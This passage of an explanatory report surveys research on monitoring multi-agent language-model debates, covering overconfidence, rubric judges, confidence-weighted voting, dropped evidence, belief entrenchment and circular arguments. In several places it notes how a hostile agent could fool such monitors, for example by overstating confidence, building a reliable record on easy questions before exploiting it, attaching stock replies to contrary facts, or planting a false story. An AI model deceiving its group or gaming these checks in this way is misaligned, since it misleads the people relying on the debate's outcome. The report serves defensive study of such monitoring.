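The third setting gives the clearest evidence that debating itself raises confidence. The models had the right number in their instructions, and their opening bets matched it on average, at 50.0%, but their bets still rose to 57.1%. Most of that increase came between the opening and the rebuttal, and the later rise of 1.3 points could be due to chance. Opening bets also varied widely between models, with a mean of 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 57% for GPT-4o-mini.

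The models may have been overconfident partly because each one bet after writing its latest speech but before reading its opponent's speech from the same round, so it always had one more of its own speeches to go on. A well-calibrated debater would allow for the speech it hadn't read. People don't seem to do much better. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who put their chances of winning at 65% on average, although their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

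Confidence rose less when the instructions changed. When Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to consider explicitly why their opponent could win, the average bet rose from 67.0% to 70.1%. Copies that were told they faced a highly skilled debater raised their bets by 6.7 points, compared with 11.1 in the ordinary debates between copies.

Overconfidence is therefore normal among honest debaters, which makes it a poor way to identify hostile ones. A monitor that flagged every participant whose final bet was above 75% would flag at least 61.7% of participants in the debates between different models, though none had orders to deceive. If one participant in ten were hostile and the monitor flagged them all, only about 15% of the participants it flagged would be hostile.

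This estimate stretches the evidence somewhat. The models bet on their chance of winning, not on the truth of any particular claim, and a monitor would normally see the speeches without the bets. Making the bets public hardly changed their average, but in about a fifth of the cases where a model's private reasoning contained a number, its public bet didn't match that reasoning. The study had no hostile debaters, so it doesn't show whether they would be even more confident. The ten models were current in early 2025, and later ones may judge their chances better.

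### Scoring support with a rubric

Developers who want to score how well an argument is supported often give the job to a second model with a rubric. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied how such scores relate to a debater's token probabilities in *The Confident Liar*. In their debates about student essays, one agent argued for an essay's strengths on a single trait, a critic argued for its weaknesses, and a third agent set the mark. GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments, and GPT-5-mini rated their reasoning against a rubric.

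The rubric judge gave each argument separate scores of 1 to 3 for following its instructions, the quality of its justification, and citing specific evidence from the essay. A critical failure, such as invented evidence, a major contradiction or a breach of the assigned role, reduced the total score to zero.

Token probabilities predicted the critical failures identified by the rubric judge with an AUROC of 0.804 for the proposing agent and 0.634 for the critic. These figures measure how well one automated signal predicts another. They don't measure how well the judge finds bad arguments, since the experiment didn't compare its verdicts with those of human readers. If the judge missed a misleading argument, a token score that also missed it would count as correct.

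The correlations with the points were modest, averaging 0.335 for the proposing agent and 0.177 for the critic, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both signals rank the arguments identically. For the use of evidence, which comes closest to support, the correlations were lower, at 0.289 and 0.103.

Even these figures are probably too high, because each is the best result from many features. Keramati and colleagues computed averages, ranges, slopes and other statistics for different stretches of each response, then reported the strongest. Some features will match the scores by chance, and the strongest is more likely than the rest to have done so. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the feature first and then try it on new essays. The experiment also covered only one kind of task, with one rubric judge.

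*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives separate results for two sets of essays. The proposing agent's AUROC was 0.849 on seventh-grade students' stories about patience and 0.759 on tenth-grade students' true stories about laughter. The critic's was 0.638 and 0.630. The averages, 0.804 and 0.634, exactly match the other paper's figures, so the two papers appear to report the same experiment and don't confirm each other.

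The title refers to the finding that the first few tokens of a response were often the most informative. Token probabilities differ most between responses at the start and then settle into similar patterns. But the best feature for the proposing agent's critical failures was the highest probability among the first three tokens in one set of essays and the median of the first five in the other, so a developer with a third set wouldn't know which to use. Three to five tokens can hardly contain an argument, and the signal may partly reflect whether a response starts with a stock phrase.

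In the companion study, the rubric judge gave the top mark for evidence in 93.1% of cases and for justification in 79.3%. Because it gave top marks so often, its scores barely distinguish between arguments and can't reveal many gaps between confidence and support.

The two debaters also failed in different ways. The proposing agent tended to present weak evidence as strong, and sometimes described features that the essay didn't have. Token probabilities worked better on these cases of unsupported confidence. The critic's most common failure was discussing the placeholders for names in the essays, despite instructions to ignore them. That breaks a rule but isn't manipulation, so the critic's AUROC of 0.634 is weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect misleading criticism.

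In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati and colleagues also suggest looking for arguments with high token probabilities and low rubric scores. This would measure the gap almost directly, but their results don't show how common such arguments are or whether they mislead anyone.

### How confident falsehoods affect a judge

Unsupported confidence matters mainly because it can win debates. Agarwal and Khanna staged debates between a true answer and a falsehood, with each of five open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) playing both debaters and the judge. They required answers of 30 to 300 words. The judge chose an answer and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

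The simplest result of such a test is the persuasion override rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna also wanted to know how firmly the judge believed it, so they introduced a confidence-weighted version, CW-POR:

CW-POR = (sum of the judge's confidence in its wrong decisions) / (sum of its confidence in all decisions)

Suppose a judge decides four debates. It is wrong once with a confidence of 0.9 and right three times with confidences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The plain override rate is 25%, but CW-POR is 0.9/2.5, or 36%, because the judge was most confident when it was wrong. Agarwal and Khanna calculated each confidence by rescaling the judge's own rating and multiplying it by a score based on token probabilities. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a token score of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

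Most of the models had their lowest CW-POR when answers were limited to between 90 and 120 words. Very short answers may give the judge too little to compare, and long ones give the false side more room for emotive language. With longer answers, Mistral 7B became more vulnerable again, while Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, stayed fairly steady. But Phi-4's stated confidence remained high even when it chose the falsehood, so checking for low confidence won't reliably catch a judge that has been misled.

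The experiment can't show how much of this was due to tone. Only the false side was told to be forceful and emotional and to admit no doubt, while the truthful side was told to explain its answer neutrally. To separate tone from content, researchers would need to test confident and neutral versions of both the true answer and the false one.

Because of the same imbalance, a monitor could do well on these debates just by recognising forceful language, much as it could with the unhedged messages in Nilayam and colleagues' experiment. Such a monitor would probably do much worse with debaters like Prasad and Nguyen's, where both sides were usually very sure of winning.

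### Weighting agents by confidence

Many designers treat confidence as useful information. According to the review in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), some systems show each agent's confidence to the other agents or to the program that combines their answers. Others use it to decide whether a debate is necessary.

A system called ReConcile uses it to weight votes. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the method, each possible answer y receives the score

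score(y) = sum of w(cᵢ) over all agents i that vote for y

where cᵢ is an agent's stated confidence and w is a function that corrects for overconfidence. The answer with the highest score wins. In the drug-trial debate, suppose that Agents B and C both state a confidence of 70% and that Agent D's blunt answer counts as 90%. Without any correction, yes gets 0.98 + 0.70 = 1.68 and no gets 0.70 + 0.90 = 1.60. The vote was tied before, and Agent A's unsupported "98%" now decides it in favour of the wrong answer. If Agent A's record shows that it is right only 55% of the time when it says 98%, the corrected score for yes is 1.25, and no wins.

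The argument for weighting is that honest agents often know something about their own reliability. In Lin and Hooi's tests of ordinary debate between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, when only one agent started with the right answer, both ended with it less than half the time. The better-informed agent had no way to signal that its answer was more reliable. Lin and Hooi therefore attached a corrected confidence score to every message. When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama-3.1-70B with corrected stated confidence, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.1% on general-knowledge questions and from 73.0% to 76.7% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

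Part of that gain may come from how the system settled disagreements. With confidence scores, it took the more confident agent's answer, and without them it chose at random. But the agents' own final answers improved too. Llama's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions rose from 76.7% to 83.1%, so the scores also seem to have helped during the discussion. Debate with confidence scores didn't always help, however. On one set of difficult calculations, Phi-4 alone got 76.0% right, and no version of its debates with GPT-4o-mini did better.

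Zhu and colleagues explain why weighting could help in theory. They start from a mathematical model of debate in which each agent keeps a count for each answer and adds one whenever it reads that answer. Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. If the agents are copies of one language model, about 60% of the answers it reads will also be right. After it reads three right answers and two wrong ones, its counts are 9 and 6, and its belief is still 60%. Debate can raise or lower an individual agent's belief in the right answer by chance, but it doesn't raise that belief on average.

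Confidence can break this deadlock, but only if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. If the right answers have a weight of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.5, the new counts are 8.7 and 5.0, and the belief in the right answer rises to 63.5%. If the weights are swapped, the belief falls to 56.4%, and further rounds are likely to lower it further. A hostile agent that always claims high confidence pushes the weights toward favoring wrong answers.

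Agents may ignore accurate confidence scores or react to them badly, so Zhu and colleagues also train agents to take account of their peers' confidence. They report better accuracy than both plain debate and a majority vote on six sets of questions. The training rewards accuracy among copies of one model, so the study doesn't test what happens when a participant lies about its confidence.

In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), each agent judges its peers by their past accuracy instead of their stated confidence. It looks up earlier debates that resembled the current one, checks how often each peer was right in them, and marks messages from peers with a good record as reliable. A hostile agent can't gain influence just by stating a higher confidence, but it could build a good record on easy or unimportant questions and exploit it later. Agents also have no record by which to judge a newcomer.

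In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise filtering messages by confidence because models often give high confidence to wrong reasoning, even after correction. Some systems instead filter by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are according to a model. Wu, Song and colleagues object that low perplexity indicates fluent text, which may still be wrong. A system that passes on only confident or fluent messages may amplify errors and make agents more likely to give in to a mistaken majority.

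Their own measurements support only part of this criticism. They had three copies of Qwen3-8B debate and counted how often an agent that was right but outnumbered switched to the majority's wrong answer. The comparison included a confidence filter, CortexDebate, and a perplexity filter, MAD-M².

| Questions | Plain debate | Confidence filter | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.3% | 19.2% | 32.7% |
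| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 51.4% | 23.3% | 70.9% |
| School science (ARC-C) | 22.5% | 16.7% | 62.5% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41.7% | 20.8% | 31.0% |

The confidence filter reduced this harmful conformity on all four sets, but the perplexity filter made it much worse on two of them. These percentages may be based on few cases, because a correct agent seldom faces a wrong majority when the group nearly always answers correctly, as it did in school mathematics. CortexDebate also has each agent read fewer peers, which could lower conformity even if the confidence scores were useless.

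On harder mathematics, the confidence filter lowered overall accuracy from 76.3% in plain debate to 69.3%. Outnumbered agents that were wrong adopted the majority's right answer in 59.6% of cases, compared with 73.9% in plain debate. The filter seems to have blocked helpful influence along with harmful influence. None of these debates included a hostile agent, so they don't show how the filter would handle one that claimed to be certain.

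Weighting votes by stated confidence gives every agent a reason to overstate it, which is the behaviour that a check for unsupported confidence is meant to catch. An operator could instead weight each vote by the support in that agent's own message. In the drug-trial debate, assuming that Agent B's evidence earns 0.95, "yes" would get 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20 and "no" would get 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45. Agent A's "98%" would then have no effect on the outcome. But this requires a rubric judge that can tell strong support from weak, and the judge in Keramati and colleagues' experiment would probably have given most of these messages nearly the same score.

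## Contrary evidence ignored or dismissed

A message can support its claim well and still omit all the evidence against it. A check for dismissed evidence therefore has to compare each message with what the other participants have already written, find the contrary facts the agent has seen, and record how the agent handled them.

### When silence is a fault

An agent can fail to accept a fact in several ways, some of them reasonable. The examples here use Agent B's confidence interval from the drug-trial debate.

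| What happens to the fact | Example | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen | The agent writes before Agent B's message reaches it | No |
| Seen but unmentioned | The agent repeats its own case | Yes, if the fact matters and there was room to reply |
| Mentioned but unanswered | "I have read the interval and I still say yes" | Yes |
| Rejected without a reason | "That interval is meaningless" | Yes |
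| Rejected for a good reason | "That interval is from a draft, and the final report corrects it" | No |

Whether an agent has seen a fact depends on how the debate runs. When all agents write at once, each reads the others' messages only in the next round, so nobody can respond to a fact that first appears in the final round. Some systems pass messages only between neighbours in a chain, so an agent at one end may not see a fact until long after agents at the other end have discussed it. A monitor that reads the whole transcript therefore needs a record of which messages each agent received.

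An agent can also give a bad reason, such as "the interval must be wrong because the drug works". A program that only checks whether a reply gives a reason would accept this one, although the reason is circular.

### How far evidence should move an agent

An agent that hardly changes its mind after reading contrary evidence isn't necessarily ignoring it. Bayes' rule gives the belief that an agent should hold after seeing a result:

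P(works | result) = P(result | works) × P(works) / P(result)

Suppose an agent has read several large trials and is 95% sure that a drug works. A peer cites a small trial that found no clear benefit. Small trials often miss real benefits, so suppose such a result would occur 30% of the time if the drug works and 45% of the time if it doesn't. The agent's new belief should be

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.45) = 0.927

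An agent that is 95% confident that a drug works should fall only to 92.7% after a new trial whose result is 1.5 times as likely if the drug doesn't work. An agent that started at 50% should fall to 40% on the same evidence. If the trial were so large that its result would occur 2% of the time with a working drug and 40% of the time otherwise, even the first agent should fall to 48.7%.

An agent can also reasonably ignore repeated mentions of the same evidence. If three peers cite the same small trial, the agent should count it once.

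A monitor therefore can't detect dismissal by measuring how much an agent's answer or confidence changes. It has to look for the agent's reason for discounting the evidence. A careful agent can name larger trials it has read, and others can then look them up. Agent A can't use this defence, because it cites no other evidence and its group has to decide what one particular trial shows.

### Counting the facts an agent answers

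A program can run the check in four steps. It lists the separate facts in one agent's turn. It judges which of them are relevant and count against another agent's answer. It then searches that agent's later turns for a passage about each fact, and gives the fact one of four labels:

- **answered**, if the agent gives a reason why the fact is wrong or doesn't change the conclusion
- **conceded**, if the agent accepts the fact and adjusts its claim
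- **dismissed**, if the agent mentions or rejects the fact without giving a reason
- **ignored**, if the agent writes nothing about it

A simple summary is

share answered = (answered + conceded) / (relevant contrary facts that the agent has seen)

Agent B cites three facts: the two means, the interval and the number of patients. Agent A writes only that the trial "changes nothing", which dismisses all three, so its share is 0/3, or 0%. If Agent A adds that 200 patients are too few to rule out a benefit of half a day, it has replied soundly to the number of patients, and its share rises to 1/3, or 33%.

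But Agent A still hasn't answered the interval, which is the most damaging fact. A trial too small to rule out a benefit can also be too small to show one, so Agent A's sound reply doesn't help its case. An operator could give the interval three times the weight of each other fact, which would make the share 1/5. The result also depends on how the program divides the text. If it treated the means and the interval as a single fact, the unweighted share would be 1/2.

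This check can catch Agent C, which the check for unsupported confidence missed. If Agent C had read Agent B's message and replied only with its favourable subgroup, its share would be 0%. But Agent D's share would also be 0% if it had read about the subgroup and replied only "No. Read the trial."

The rules of a debate also affect the labels. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Under those rules, a debater that can't answer a fact can only dismiss it, ignore it or invent an answer. The instructions therefore partly cause the dismissal, and a monitor should expect it from honest debaters assigned the wrong side.

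### How reliably people and programs find unanswered points

Competitive debaters have long kept notes on which arguments their opponents have dropped. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes TreeDebater, a debating program that takes such notes in a tree. It marks each new claim as "proposed" and changes the mark to "attacked" when an opponent challenges it, adding the attack as a branch. Any claim still marked "proposed" after the opponent's next turn has gone unanswered, but the tree doesn't record whether the attacks on other claims were any good.

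*Conch* (2025) describes a tool that shows human analysts which sessions of a debate covered each point of disagreement. In a Chinese debate about choosing a university subject, one analyst could see that the point "Path to Happiness" came up mainly in the first half. She could use this pattern to look for a dropped argument, although the two sides may have settled the point. Prasad and Nguyen instead used language models as judges and instructed them to note every claim that had received no response. Those judges disagreed about who had won, so a single judge's list of dropped arguments would need checking.

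*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) used an older method, counting words, to study 108 public debates between teams of human experts. It identified the 20 words that most distinguished each side's opening statements from its opponent's, then measured how much each side used the other's words later on. In a debate about millennials, one team said that this generation volunteers more than any other. The opposing team took up the word "volunteering" and replied that young people do it for college applications.

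Shared words show that a side touched on a topic, but not that it answered the point. Zhang and colleagues also tracked words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other used at least twice. Three annotators read 50 of these in context. Opponents challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in seven. Four cases were unclear and 13 were invalid, often because the same word referred to different ideas. The method can also miss a reply that uses different words.

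With such features, a model predicted the winner of a debate 65% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy measures how well the model predicted the audience's vote, not how well it found unanswered points. Winners took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did, so engaging with the other side may help persuade a human audience.

Agreement between human annotators gives some idea of how difficult each step is. Researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa:

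κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If two annotators agree on 90% of facts but each labels 90% of all facts "answered", they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

In *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), eight annotators decided whether each argument matched each of several short key points, a task similar to matching a fact with a later reply. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.5, and Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for larger groups, was 0.44, even after the researchers discarded annotators who agreed too little with the others. Judging whether one argument attacks another seems easier. In *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments* (2014), two annotators separated attacks from unrelated pairs in a sample of 80, with a kappa of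 0.77.

Whether a reply is a real answer is harder to test. In *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (2019), annotators first decided whether a speech mentioned a claim, then whether a rebuttal was a plausible response to it. Most annotators found the rebuttal plausible in 87% of cases, even though its writer had no particular speech in mind. A stock reply can therefore easily pass for an answer, and a hostile agent could raise its share of contrary facts answered by attaching a stock reply to each one.

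### Facts that disappear from honest discussions

Agents also lose evidence when nobody is trying to mislead them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Deliberative Illusion* with DelibTrace, a method they developed to track individual facts through a discussion. They collected 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit on which human readers had disagreed, and 1,044 news articles about contested issues. Each came with a yes-or-no question.

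GPT-5 split each text into short statements of a single fact and merged those that overlapped. It then marked the facts that could influence the answer as critical. News articles averaged 47 statements before merging and 15.8 afterwards, of which 8.2 were critical. GPT-5 also divided the facts into four incomplete views that together covered all of them.

Each agent received one view and an assigned answer. It wrote an opening post that had to mention all its facts, then revised its position over three rounds after reading other agents' posts. After each round, GPT-5 listed the facts still in each post. The next table shows the share of critical facts that remained in at least one agent's post, in groups where every agent read all the others' posts.

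| Model | Dilemmas, round 1 | Dilemmas, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 46.5% | 65.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 92.9% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 92.4% | 71.5% |

When a GPT-4.1 group discussed a typical news article, its opening posts contained nearly all of the roughly eight critical facts. After three rounds, fewer than three remained.

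Discussion caused most of that loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts three times without reading one another's, their groups' share of the critical facts about news fell by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 points in full discussion. Agents seem to drop details as they summarise and respond to their peers. GPT-4.1 may lose more because it writes briefly. In a separate test, its summaries of news articles averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

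The design of the discussion probably also contributed. Agents were asked to keep their facts as far as possible, but also to write a single paragraph. In later rounds, they saw their own and their peers' previous posts, but not the original list of facts. Once every agent had left a fact out, none of them could answer it or bring it back. A monitor with the full transcript might accuse them of ignoring evidence that they could no longer see. Operators could prevent this by giving agents a shared list of facts throughout the discussion, which Wan and colleagues suggest as future work.

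Their scores for individual agents look worse, with between 11.6% and 38.8% of critical facts retained after three rounds. These scores use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts on both lists by the number on either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

In one example, an agent started with six facts. By the second round it had kept two and picked up one from its peers. Its score was 2/7, or 28.6%, although it had kept a third of its facts. An agent that kept all six and learned six more would score only 50%. The index lowers an agent's score for learning from its peers, which is the purpose of the discussion. The group figures in the table don't have this problem, because together the agents start with every fact on the list.

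The agents' answers converged while the agents dropped facts, so a reader who saw only the final posts might take the consensus as a sign that the group had weighed all the evidence. GPT-5 classified the surviving facts as seriously misleading about the original issue in 33.9% of news cases after the first round and 58.4% after the third. For the dilemmas, the figure rose from 31.0% to 64.5%. The surviving facts were true, but they tended to be more general than the lost ones.

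Wan and colleagues compared some of GPT-5's judgements with those of three human annotators. When asked which of two facts was critical to the issue, the annotators matched GPT-5's label 76.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They agreed with GPT-5 on which facts a post mentioned 90.0% of the time. Judging whether a fact is critical therefore seems harder than judging whether a post mentions it, and the check for dismissed evidence depends on both. The annotators didn't test GPT-5's judgement of whether the surviving facts were misleading.

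The loss of facts may also lead to wrong answers, but the evidence for that is weaker. Wan and colleagues selected dilemmas on which people agreed and a single model with all the facts gave the accepted answer. After discussion, the group of agents was wrong in 19.2% of cases. Because they chose only cases that the model had already got right, the same model could have done worse on a second attempt even without discussion. The agents also started with partial facts and assigned answers, which may have caused some of the errors.

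Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but few extra facts. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts about news, little more than the 56.2% average for groups made up entirely of one of those models. The mixed group's larger lead over a group of three GPT versions, which kept 35.7%, is therefore weak evidence that mixing models from different companies helps.

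A hostile agent can make the loss worse. In a further test with GPT-4.1 and news articles, one agent received a false story and the others received true facts. The false story appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, and only 19.3% of the critical facts survived. In the news groups without a hostile agent, 32.2% survived, so the hostile agent probably lowered survival by about 13 percentage points. Wan and colleagues instead use 46.5% as the figure for groups without the hostile agent, which implies a drop of 27 points, but that figure matches their result for the moral dilemmas.

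DelibTrace counts favourable facts as well as contrary ones, and it doesn't track whether an agent gave a reason for leaving a fact out. Its results therefore don't measure how often agents dismiss contrary evidence. They show that honest agents often stop mentioning important facts, so a monitor that treated every omission as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

### Majorities that grow without new evidence

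A group may also settle more firmly on an answer without finding any new support for it. Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* using Fibonacci Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from a pile, each taking at most twice as many as the opponent just took. The best move can be calculated, so the researchers knew when a model was wrong.

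Researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often a model chose each move, then compared this with its choices after three rounds of debate. When a model chose one move in more than half of its initial responses, it chose that move even more often after the debate, whether the move was good or bad.

Oh and colleagues describe the process with a formula for two agents:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ² + 2pₜ(1 − pₜ)p₀

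Here pₜ is the probability of choosing a move after round t, and p₀ is its probability before the debate. If both agents favour the move, they keep it. If only one does, they settle on it with probability p₀. A move that starts at 70% rises to 78%, 85% and then 90% over three rounds. One that starts at 30% falls to 10%, even if it is the best move, because the formula doesn't account for the quality of the arguments.

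The formula fits the results well on average, with a mean error of −2.5%, but positive and negative errors can cancel in a mean. An estimate of 70% from 20 responses also has a standard error of about 10 points. In the model by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, debate leaves an agent's average belief unchanged, so its prediction differs from the formula's. The behaviour in this game may not carry over to other questions.

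In Bayesian terms, entrenched agents count the same evidence more than once, as if each copy of the model were an independent source.

This experiment measured which moves agents chose, not how they handled evidence. An agent that ignored a correct counterargument would produce the same result as one that considered it carefully and misunderstood it. In one debate the researchers show, an agent proposed the best move, but the group settled on a worse one. A monitor would have to read the other agents' replies to tell whether they dismissed that agent's argument.

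### Ignored corrections in failed debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined such replies in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 debates and similar group tasks in subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming, and analysed 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Language models summarised each transcript and helped sort the errors into categories. Several categories concern neglected evidence, and one debate can fall into more than one category.

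| What went wrong | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents ignored a correction or adopted it too weakly | 697 | 21.7% |
| Agents ignored a useful correction, contradiction, test result or warning | 494 | 15.4% |
| Agents ignored a result from a tool or source, or didn't share it | 300 | 9.3% |
| Agents failed to challenge weak reasoning or use strong evidence | 156 | 4.9% |

The top two categories have nearly the same meaning, so a label such as "ignored correction" depends partly on the labeller's judgement. The first category belongs to a broader group of debates in which agents kept a mistaken view of the problem after a correction. This group accounted for 62.1% of the failures.

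Three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, and their sets of detailed labels had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.73. The automatic labels scored 0.84 against the final human ones on micro-F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate across all labels. Common labels dominate this score, so it doesn't establish how well the method detects ignored evidence. Models gave weak and uneven results when they were simply given a whole debate and asked for the labels. They had particular trouble following evidence between turns and deciding whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

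Pitre and colleagues also looked at 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Errors in using tools or evidence appeared in 39% of these and 38% of comparable debates that ended wrongly, so a monitor that flagged every such error would flag many successful groups. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the two groups had different labelling instructions, and those for failed debates were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong.

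After a group had agreed too early, its agents later ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of cases, 2.79 times the rate at the same stage of comparable debates. This may be because agents stop checking once they agree. Groups that ignored a tool's result were also somewhat more likely to agree too early afterwards. Neither pattern proves that one error caused the other.

Larger groups were less likely to accept a correct minority's answer. With three agents, the group overruled a correct minority in 11.4% of debates and ended with the right answer despite a wrong initial majority in 7.9%. With seven agents, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. Better access to evidence helped far more than extra agents. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Many of the failures without retrieval probably involved evidence that the agents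 had never seen, so no check on their replies could fault them for ignoring it.

### Opponents that bring evidence back

In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe DebateCV, a fact-checking system that uses opposing debaters to catch overlooked evidence. One agent argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a moderator then gives a verdict. Both debaters receive the same evidence, so lack of access can't explain why either one omits part of it.

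The DebateCV paper compares its debate system with a single model and a vote of three models. One example is the false claim that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. The single model accepted the claim because parliament had rejected an amendment that would have added such a duty. It overlooked the law itself, which already contained the duty. The three voting models gave the law's text too little weight. In the debate, the opposing agent quoted the law and pointed out that parliament had rejected the amendment as redundant, and the moderator then reached the correct verdict.

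In another example, models speculated about whether the premier of the Australian state of Victoria had sold water rights to China. The single model called the claim false because the premier had said he didn't intend to change his approach to China, which is at best indirect evidence. Both debaters speculated too, one from the premier's friendly attitude to foreign business and the other from the absence of any recorded approval. The moderator noticed that neither had evidence of a sale and correctly ruled that there wasn't enough evidence to decide. The debaters didn't correct each other's weak reasoning, and the verdict depended on the moderator.

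He and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate types of error, so they don't show how often models overlook evidence or speculate. The overall accuracy figures give only indirect support. Given the evidence human fact-checkers had used, GPT-4o alone gave the right verdict on 64.2% of claims, a vote of three reached 71.2%, and debate with a GPT-4o moderator reached 75.8%. But two agents that cooperated instead of arguing reached 75.2%, so most of the gain may not require an opponent.

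Debate also made one error more common. When the evidence came from an automatic search, a Llama-3.1 moderator without special training labeled it conflicting or selective in 26.2% of the cases where another verdict was correct, compared with 12.6% for the same model working alone. The moderator seems to have treated a reply as a sign that the evidence was in dispute. After training on debates with known verdicts, its rate of this error fell to 1.5%. A monitor that counts any reply as an adequate answer could make the same mistake, so developers should test it on replies that mention a piece of evidence without weakening it.

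## Circular arguments and automatic fallacy detection

A participant can reply to every contrary fact and still give no independent reason for its conclusion. For example, "The interval must be wrong because the drug works" is a reply to Agent B, but only someone who already believes the drug works would accept it. To catch this, a monitor has to trace what each claim depends on. It also needs a definition of circularity that doesn't include sound reasoning.

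### Two definitions of circularity

Under a restatement definition, an argument is circular if one of its premises (the claims it offers as reasons) restates its conclusion, perhaps in different words. "The drug is effective because it works" is a simple example. A longer argument is also circular if its reasons eventually depend on the conclusion.

Under a dependence definition, an argument is circular if one of its premises is acceptable only to someone who already accepts the conclusion. The philosopher Douglas Walton took roughly this approach to the fault, which is traditionally called begging the question. An argument is supposed to persuade a listener who doubts its conclusion, and a circular argument can't, because the listener has no separate reason to believe that premise.

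Neither definition should count an ordinary deduction as circular. Agent B could argue that a trial doesn't establish a benefit if its interval includes zero, that this trial's interval includes zero, and that this trial therefore doesn't establish a benefit. Neither premise restates the conclusion, and someone who doubts the conclusion can check the interval in the trial report and the rule in a statistics textbook. An old objection, usually associated with John Stuart Mill, is that every such deduction begs the question because the premises together already contain the conclusion. A monitor that asked a model whether "the premises already contain the conclusion" might flag every valid proof for that reason.

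Some valid deductions fail the dependence test. An agent might argue that patients over 65 recovered faster because all twelve subgroups in the trial did. The premise doesn't restate the conclusion, but if the agents can establish the general claim only by checking each subgroup, someone who doubts the result for the over-65s has no reason to accept the general claim. If the trial report states the general result, the doubter can accept it on the report's authority, and the argument isn't circular. The same argument can therefore be circular for one listener but not for another.

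Two claims can also support each other without the argument being fallacious. Suppose an agent claims that a drug reduces inflammation and that it shortens recovery, and offers each claim as a reason to believe the other. Blood tests support the first claim and a large trial supports the second. This argument is circular under the restatement definition, because the reasons for each claim lead back to that claim, but not under the dependence definition, because a doubter can start from the blood tests or the trial. The agent could still go wrong by counting the blood tests twice, once as direct evidence of reduced inflammation and again as part of the support that claim gets from shorter recovery.

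The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford went further in 2007 and used probability theory to defend some arguments that look circular. One of their examples is, roughly, that electrons exist because a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, shows the tracks that electrons leave. Calling them electron tracks takes the existence of electrons for granted. But the tracks are also an observation, and one that is more likely if electrons exist. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that electrons exist, and that such tracks would appear 80% of the time if they do and 20% of the time if they don't. Bayes' rule gives

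(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.63

so the listener should now be 63% sure. Had the tracks been equally likely either way, the listener would have stayed at 30%. On this view the strength of an argument depends on its content, and two arguments of the same circular form can differ greatly in strength. The whole gain comes from the observation, however, and going round the circle again adds nothing.

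| Argument | Does the conclusion reappear? | Does a premise depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A's loop | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B's deduction | No | No |
| The over-65s, without the trial report | No | Yes |
| Inflammation and recovery | Yes | No |
| Electron tracks | Yes, in the wording | No |

The dependence definition gives better verdicts, but to apply it a monitor has to know what other evidence the listener has. The restatement definition can be applied with little more than the text, but it also flags harmless loops. A practical compromise is to search the text for loops and then look for independent evidence for the claims in them. This would still miss the argument about the over-65s, which contains no loop.

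### Searching a support graph for cycles

A support graph shows the claims in a debate as points, with an arrow from each reason to the claim it supports. A program can use one to find circular arguments in five steps:

1. List the separate claims in the messages.
2. Merge claims that mean the same thing.
3. Draw an arrow wherever a participant offers one claim as a reason for another.
4. Follow the arrows from each claim, and record a cycle whenever a path leads back to its start.
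5. Check whether any claim in the cycle has support from outside it.

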